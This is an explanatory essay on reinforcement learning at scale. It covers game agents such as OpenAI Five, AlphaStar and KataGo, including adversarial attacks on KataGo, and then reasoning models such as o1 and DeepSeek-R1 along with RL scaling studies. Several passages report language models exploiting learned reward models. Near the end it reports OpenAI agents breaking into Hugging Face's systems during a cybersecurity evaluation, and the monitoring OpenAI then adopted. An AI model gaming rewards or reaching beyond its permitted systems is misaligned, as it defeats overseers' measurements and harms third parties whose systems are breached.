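Better methods cut the compute needed to train a strong agent, but the famous agents still learned from far more play than a person could fit into a lifetime. Critics objected that the Dota and StarCraft agents played under conditions that favored them, and that people could beat superhuman programs once they had time to look for weaknesses.

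### Thousands of lifetimes of practice

A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years spends 8 × 365 × 10 = 29,200 hours on the game, or about 3.3 years without a break. For Go, the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. The agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Its experience | Human experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
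| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 3.3 years | 13,500 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 version | Up to 200 years | 3.3 years | 60 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | 50,000 games | 580 |

AlphaStar's ratio leaves out the human games it imitated first.

PPO learned best when it used each piece of data about once, which Berner and colleagues said "underlines how sample inefficient" their algorithms were. OpenAI wrote that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulator. It presented the robot hand as a partial workaround, and called learning from less experience one of the next challenges for RL.

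The ratio is a bit unfair to the agent, because a new Dota player already knows a lot about the world and can read a guide, while OpenAI Five started from random parameters. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, Packt Hub (2019) quoted a tweet that compared it to an insect "trained on an evolutionary timescale", which acts on instinct and can't quickly pick up new skills. On this view, some of the 45,000 years correspond to evolution rather than practice. But people learn Dota in a few years even though human evolution didn't include the game.

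N0tail, one of OG's players, expected his team to adapt quickly. Irpan (2019) reports that he was sure OG would win at least one of five more games, and believed they would start winning very reliably over 50 games. OG didn't get those games, but the public got to play five days later.

Researchers have since greatly reduced the amount of experience agents need in simpler games. A common test, Atari 100k, limits an agent to 100,000 actions per game, or just under two hours of play. Rainbow, the Atari agent that Irpan complained about in 2018, needed 83 hours to reach the human level on the median game. In 2021, EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, scored 109% of the human level on the median game within the two-hour limit. It learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead, much as AlphaZero searches with the real rules.

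The 2023 agent Bigger, Better, Faster reached roughly human level overall on the same test without search. It used a larger network than earlier agents, trained many times on its stored experience, and periodically reset part of the network to prevent overfitting. PPO works poorly with that much reuse, so some of OpenAI Five's need for data came from its choice of algorithm rather than from RL in general.

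Nobody seems to have shown similar efficiency on a game like Dota. When simulation takes little compute, researchers still often train agents on large amounts of experience, as Google DeepMind did with its Craftax agent in 2026. Language models can instead write programs that play the game, though GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft programs have only played against the built-in AI.

### Seventeen heroes

OpenAI Five and OG played a reduced version of Dota. The program supported 17 of the full game's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed a few items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering. In June 2018, it had also excluded wards, which let a team watch distant parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, although it called both central to professional play. It had added them by the OG match.

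The small pool of 17 heroes made choosing heroes much easier, because a computer could rate all 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups. With 117 heroes there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and Irpan pointed out that the full pool would require a learned method of drafting. He also regretted that strategies learned with 17 heroes might not work in the full game, which limited what human players could learn from the program.

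Berner and colleagues also trained agents on larger pools of up to 80 heroes. Early in training, the 80-hero agent needed about a quarter more updates than the 17-hero agent to reach the same rating. They hypothesized that a full run with the larger pool would reach a similar level with about 20% more training time.

This experiment shows only that learning many heroes did little harm to an agent's play with five of them, because the team tested every agent with the same five to make the comparison fair. It didn't measure how well the agent played the other 75. When OpenAI added heroes to its main agent's training, up to a total of 25, the agent played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. Tencent had similar trouble going from 20 heroes to 40 in *Honor of Kings* and solved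 it by changing the order of training. Restricting the number of heroes therefore probably hid a real difficulty, but one that researchers could overcome.

### Interfaces and reaction times

OpenAI Five got the position, health and items of every visible unit directly from the game's software at every step. Human players have to move their view around the map and click on units to get this information. Irpan wrote in 2018 that the agent could observe the game far better than any human, and that he had no problem with this.

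Berner and colleagues replied that they wanted to study strategic planning, not vision, and that they didn't think the difference in inputs biased the comparison with humans much. Their interest in planning is a good reason not to use pixels, but it doesn't address the advantage of seeing everything at once. For example, they noticed that the agent judged very precisely when a hero with low health could risk an attack, and exact health figures for everyone in view must make that easier.

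Reaction time was also a point of contention. In June 2018 the program reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than any human. The final version took 217 milliseconds. It looked at the game every fourth frame and its response took effect four frames later, so it reacted to a surprise after five to eight frames, or 6.5 on average, with the game running at 30 frames a second. OpenAI accepted the delay partly to save compute, because the game could keep running while the network worked out its action.

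In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and they probably take longer in a real match. The agent was still a little faster, and its reactions didn't slow down when a lot was happening. Irpan thought the final version looked like a player with very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones.

AlphaStar caused a bigger argument. The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 could see the whole visible map without moving a camera. DeepMind said the agents averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals. Critics answered that an average doesn't show short bursts during battles, when speed matters most, and that many of a human's clicks do nothing useful. Irpan mentioned AlphaStar's success with Stalkers, a Protoss unit, as a possible strategic discovery, but noted that this seemed to require very precise control.

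For the later games on Battle.net, DeepMind made the agent use a camera and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. One of these actions could select units, give an order and pick a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions. By that count, AlphaStar could reach almost 800 a minute. Camera movements also used up the allowance, although the game doesn't count them.

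TLO, who helped DeepMind set the limits, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. His involvement makes him a less independent judge, but DeepMind's ablations give his view some support, because removing the limit made the agent weaker in the smaller test setup.

### The public Dota games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five. It faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

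The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people usually quit when they were losing, although a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so including them barely changes the win rate.

The agent's losses are more informative than its win percentage. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. One team won ten in a row. The agent didn't learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a strategy that worked could repeat it.

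ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the ten-win team avoided fights, where the agent was strongest, and attacked buildings in different lanes. The team killed the agent's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings there are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. Its heroes used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to attack a building and escape. Once the agent's main building was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and the agent was slow to defend.

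Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots, and that this made OpenAI more confident that future AI systems could be made robust. He was right that the strategy took skill, since most of the players who won were among the best in the game. But a method that wins ten times in a row is a reliable exploit for anyone who can carry it out. Brockman also acknowledged that the agent's scripted parts were a weakness that more training wouldn't fix, though the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

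The public played a total of 10.7 years of game time against the agent, less than 1/4,000 of the game time it used in training, and found a strategy it couldn't handle.

### Adversarial policies in Go

Four days of public games is a short test for exploitable weaknesses. The Go program KataGo had been available since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, but nobody is known to have exploited its biggest weakness until researchers attacked it with RL in 2022.

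In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies, which learn to make one particular opponent play badly rather than to play well in general. The opponent, called the victim, doesn't change during the attack. The attacker can give the victim's network any position and see its output, but can't see its parameters. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

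The training was similar to AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the final KataGo, so the adversary started against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. A simple rule restricting when KataGo could pass stopped this attack, so the team trained another adversary against the protected version.

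This one exposed a much deeper problem. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group with some of the adversary's stones inside, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the whole group, often until one move before.

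The cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary examined 600 positions per move, and KataGo's search varied:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

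Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, so a single rating can't describe all of them. KataGo is far stronger than any human, but it is still far from the unexploitable play that idealized self-play reaches in theory.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo.

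### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and tried two other repairs. New or retrained adversaries beat all of them:

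| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Victim's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced a different adversary. More search still helped. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attack won 27% of games against the December 2023 network when that network used 65,536 visits.

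The December network also had a new weakness, unrelated to rings. An adversary got it to give up two stones needlessly, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back. The recapture was illegal under the rule against repeating an earlier position, and KataGo made this mistake despite having trained with that rule. The adversary won 91% of games against the network searching with 512 visits, and needed only 6% as much compute to train.

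For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary, then trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had seen. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much compute as that version, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. The repair therefore made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds.

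KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the board, learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings of stones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program to about top human level using a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutions in this way. It had the same weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause, since an opponent that makes the same misjudgement will never punish it.

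If this is right, AlphaStar's league is a more promising model than plain self-play, because its exploiters are essentially adversarial policies that keep attacking the main agents as they learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods of this kind but didn't test them on Go. The newest KataGo network they attacked is from May 2024. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but their experiment gives little reason to think this will remove the weakness unless training also changes in other ways.

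### François Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can produce skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up the best move for every position in a table would never lose, but the table would be useless for any other game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

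One of Chollet's examples was OpenAI Five, which had a huge amount of practice on a few heroes, yet the public found ways to beat it within days. It could handle situations it hadn't met in training, since Dota has far too many for it to have met them all. It could also play alongside human teammates, which OpenAI had never trained it to do. But it needed a lot more training to learn even a few more heroes, which is a sign of low intelligence by Chollet's definition.

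OpenAI's researchers could reply that they built the agent to answer a different question, whether deep RL could learn to plan over a long game. Giving PPO as much experience as it needed was a fair way to test that, and Chollet's argument doesn't undermine the result.

The evidence from Dota counts against OpenAI's hope, expressed in 2018, that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". The trained agent only ever played Dota, and OpenAI's robot hand reused the agent's training system but none of its skills.

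## Reinforcement learning at scale in reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI Five and the robot hand started from random parameters, and each learned one task. The large RL runs that began to appear in 2024 started from language models that had already learned a lot from text. RL trained these models to write out a long chain of steps before answering, which made them reasoning models. The reward was usually verifiable, meaning that a program could check the model's output, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. This reward is similar to Dota's score, but it is available only for questions with checkable answers.

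### The two curves of o1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute o1 used to think before answering. In both, accuracy rises steadily as compute increases on a logarithmic scale. The charts omit the absolute amounts of compute. OpenAI also did not describe the learning rule, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 used a standard algorithm.

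OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, Elo | 808 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, questions on many subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. On some ordinary writing tasks, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because o1 also used far more test-time compute, and OpenAI didn't say it built o1 from GPT-4o.

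### DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released in January and published in *Nature* that September, explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. In the paper's most informative experiment, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions.

R1-Zero earned rewards for a correct final answer or working code, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks, because it had found that language models learn to exploit such reward models in large RL runs.

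The learning rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For a group of G answers with rewards r, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three answers are correct, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore affect training the most. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

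GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces a mistaken step in an answer that turns out to be correct. A critic could in principle distinguish the good steps from the bad ones, but training one takes extra compute. GRPO instead averages over many answers, which is easy because a language model can repeatedly attempt the same question from scratch.

GRPO then uses the advantages in PPO's clipped objective, along with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. For the first RL stage of R1, the finished model, DeepSeek set the clipping range to 10, compared with the 0.2 that worked best in the original PPO experiments. At that setting, clipping affects only good answers that have become more than 11 times as likely, so it rarely applies. DeepSeek researchers had published GRPO in 2024, before R1, so it counts as a standard algorithm.

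DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches.

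R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, further supervised training and a second RL stage. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. The second RL stage used rewards based on learned preferences only for the last 400 of its 1,700 updates, because training on these rewards for longer led the model to exploit them.

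### RL compute catches up with pretraining

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. InstructGPT's PPO stage used less than half that share.

R1-Zero's RL run used about as much compute as OpenAI Five's, if OpenAI Five's total includes the GPUs that chose its actions as well as its optimizers. If each GPU is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves a third of that, R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours come to about 1,400 petaflop/s-days.

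RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord cites a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 that suggests xAI was by then using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

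Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that RL compute couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months for long. At that rate, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

### A curve for 100,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI's charts showed that o1 improved with more RL, but other researchers couldn't use them to predict how much another model would improve. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a formula that could predict this. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on worked solutions, then applied RL on mathematics problems. A typical run used 80 GPUs, with 64 generating answers and 16 updating the model. Every 100 updates, they tested the model 16 times on each of 1,000 problems kept out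 of training.

The team first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 hours. Finally, they ran ScaleRL for 100,000 hours. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the initial pass rate and C is the compute used so far. The ceiling A is the pass rate that training approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, fitted on data up to 50,000 hours, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 hours. After 100,000 hours, the model should have made

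$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/100{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.98$$

of its possible gain. The same formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The second half of the run closely followed the prediction. This was a fairly easy test, because the curve was already almost flat. Doubling the compute from 50,000 hours should add about 5% of the possible gain, or at most three percentage points, and the ceiling is uncertain by about two points. But the S-curve did do better than a power law, the usual formula for pretraining. When fitted to the same data, the power law put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem.

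The ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, although AIME scores rose along with the pass rate.

### What raised the ceiling

The team could raise the ceiling by making the batches, the answers or the model larger:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
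| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

At 5,000 hours, the smaller-batch run had made 79% of its possible gain and the larger-batch run only 21%. By 100,000 hours, the larger batch is ahead on the fitted curves, at 0.63 or more against 0.61. A researcher who compared the two only in short runs would have picked the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues connect this to Sutton's bitter lesson, and suggest fitting the curve early to predict which method will perform better later.

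The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute, so what a model learns before RL strongly affects what RL can achieve.

The effect of the learning rule is more complicated. Two changes to a simple version of GRPO raised the ceiling a lot. One was calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the GPUs that write answers and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this error distorts the probability ratio in the objective.

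The other change was to replace the loss with one called CISPO. When PPO's clipping would drop a token from the gradient, CISPO caps the token's weight, much as V-trace does, so the token still contributes.

In the usual asynchronous setup, GPUs generate a whole batch of answers with one version of the model. To reduce policy lag, ScaleRL sent them new parameters partway through generating answers, which kept the data fresher and left fewer machines idle. This mainly made training more efficient. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers of different lengths and how to normalize the advantages, also mostly affected efficiency.

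But when Khatri and colleagues undid the full recipe's choices one at a time, the ceiling always stayed within their margin of error. Even returning to the older loss mostly made learning slower, with an exponent B of 1.77 instead of 2.01. A change can therefore raise a weak recipe's ceiling but not a strong one's. They kept all the components because some made training more stable. DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, for example, became unstable in their setup after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit.

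ScaleRL used only previously published methods, and it beat the four earlier recipes the team tested. This supports the claim that existing algorithms scale, but researchers had to run experiments to find out which ones do. The 100,000 GPU-hour run used less than a quarter of the study's compute, and much of the rest went to comparing options.

### Model size and the number of attempts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family. They used GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the test loss L, the share of problems a model got wrong. For a model with N parameters and compute C, they fitted

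$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Larger models have a larger k, so they learn faster, but k can't exceed K_max. The benefit of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could make more updates. A fit to the smaller models predicted the largest model's learning speed well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models.

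This formula is a power law, which Khatri and colleagues found misleading for long runs. Both studies can be right, because Tan and colleagues say their straight-line trend holds while performance is rising rapidly, and the middle of an S-curve can look like a straight line on a log-log plot.

Tan and colleagues also found that training models on the same problems up to 25 times didn't significantly reduce performance, provided the total amount of training stayed the same. At 100 repetitions, the models overfitted. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that reusing Dota data slowed learning, because that experiment reused the same recorded play, while a language model generates new answers each time it is given a problem.

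Training on mathematics raised scores on new mathematics tests but barely helped with programming or science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of answers among problems, attempts per problem and updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to a limit. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts per problem did better than larger numbers up to 2,048.

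Sampling many answers per problem is especially useful on hard problems, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

These studies give separate rules for model size, number of attempts and training time. Nearly all their evidence comes from mathematics, which is why Zheng and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws for game agents, call the language-model work domain-specific.

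### Toby Ord's case against RL scaling

Ord argues that improving a language model with RL takes a lot of compute. In OpenAI's two charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take roughly 10,000 times more RL compute. The slope is similar in OpenAI's chart for o3, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

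He then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step by thinking longer would take about 1,000 times more compute per answer. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking longer does, matching the step would take a million times more RL compute.

At first, labs could scale up RL without adding much to total training compute, because they had used so little for RL. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by only 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute.

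The slopes are solid evidence about o1 and o3, but the million-fold figure is much less certain because it combines a slope from one mathematics exam with rough estimates of how thinking trades off against training, one of which comes from board games. Better methods could also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues got different ceilings from different recipes, and a larger pretrained model got more from the same RL compute. A lab that improves its base models and methods along with its RL runs won't just follow o1's curve.

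The slope may also be poor partly because answers get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more compute allows only about ten times as many updates. Labs could limit this effect by controlling answer length, although Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers raised the ceiling.

Ord's comparison also treats RL and thinking time as substitutes, when RL is partly what makes long thinking useful. Ord acknowledges this and estimates that RL let one model use chains of thought about 30 times longer. He concludes that the gains require more compute each time someone uses the model. But if a model without RL stops improving however long it thinks, no amount of test-time compute can replace RL. Comparing slopes can't show where each model stops improving.

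### New ability or better odds

Sceptics also argue that RL adds no new ability and only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, the trained model does far better on a test that allows one attempt, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

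GRPO gives this view some support, because the model can't learn from a problem it never solves. Any new ability has to come indirectly, for example when practice on easier problems makes a harder one solvable for the first time.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. On problems that the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, RL mainly made it more reliable, raising the worst result in a set of attempts. On problems that it solved at most once in 16 attempts, RL raised the best result, so the model solved problems that it had previously missed in the same number of attempts. The base model might still have solved them with thousands more attempts. *ProRL* (2025), as Khatri and colleagues summarize it, reported that long RL training had produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

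The answer probably depends on the problems and on how long training lasts. In practice, the difference is often small. A correct solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts has little use unless someone can recognize it, and a model that finds it on the first try has become much more useful.

### OpenAI's largest RL run in 2026

In August 2026, security and alignment concerns delayed OpenAI's largest planned RL run. OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

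On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold while OpenAI ran smaller tests of its models' behaviour and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that this run had restarted on 28 August but that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

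Unlike OpenAI Five, which could do no harm outside its copies of Dota, a language model that learns to use tools may run code on real computers during training, and a flaw in the environment can give it access to other systems. OpenAI responded by isolating its training environments more strictly and monitoring all RL training in which its most capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

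OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. That figure doesn't separate RL from pretraining, so it doesn't show whether Ord was right about the end of cheap RL scaling.

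## What reasoning models took from AlphaGo

Reasoning models resemble AlphaGo in two ways. They learn from results that a program can check, and they do better with more time to think. But their learning rule is closer to OpenAI Five's. DeepSeek's GRPO is a variant of PPO, while AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match the results of a search. The other parts of the comparison fit to varying degrees:

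| AlphaGo Zero | Nearest equivalent in a reasoning model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | Answer checker or software tests | The checker judges the result, not each step |
| Games against itself | Problems the model writes for itself | Most reasoning models still train on human questions |
| Tree search | Long written chain of thought | The model itself learns when to go back and try something else |
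| Value network | Learned judge of reasoning steps | DeepSeek tried one and dropped it |

Reasoning models are also more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero, because they start from human text. This starting point seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they made no meaningful progress on the AIME mathematics exam. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

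### Tree search over text

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's search directly. The team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that MCTS could branch at each one, and used a pretrained value model to guide the search. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. Search with a pretrained value model could improve answers, but repeating the process didn't keep improving the language model as it had in Go.

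One reason was the number of branches. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so three moves give about 16 million sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, three tokens give 10¹⁵ sequences, and may not make three words. A search can ignore most of these, since a language model gives most continuations almost no probability. But many of the likely ones say the same thing in different words, and the search can waste visits on them. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which sometimes left the model stuck on answers that were only locally good.

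The value model was the other difficulty. A position in Go has the same value however the players reached it (apart from the rule on repeated positions), and every finished game gives an exact result to learn from. A half-written solution is harder to judge. It may contain a mistake that the model later corrects, so the quality of the text so far is weak evidence about the final answer. DeepSeek also gave this difficulty as one reason for using GRPO, which has no value model.

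DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. It was hard to define where one step ends and the next begins, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Labels from other models weren't reliable enough, and people couldn't label steps at the required scale. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to stop this took more compute. Even a reward model that judges 95% of steps correctly, with independent errors, would judge every step of a 64-step solution correctly only 4% of the time.

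Judging finished answers is easier and can improve accuracy. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Taking the most common answer raised its score to 86.7%, so voting achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with a perfect judge.

DeepSeek said that its failures didn't rule these methods out. *DeepSearch* (2025) put MCTS back into training by cutting solutions into blocks of 256 tokens, which avoids having to define a reasoning step. Solutions were limited to 16,384 tokens, or 64 blocks. Longer blocks made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. The training lasted only 100 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so it doesn't show whether the method would keep working in a large run.

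### AlphaProof and exact rules

A search much like AlphaZero's works in mathematics when a program can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving agent, which uses Lean as its environment.

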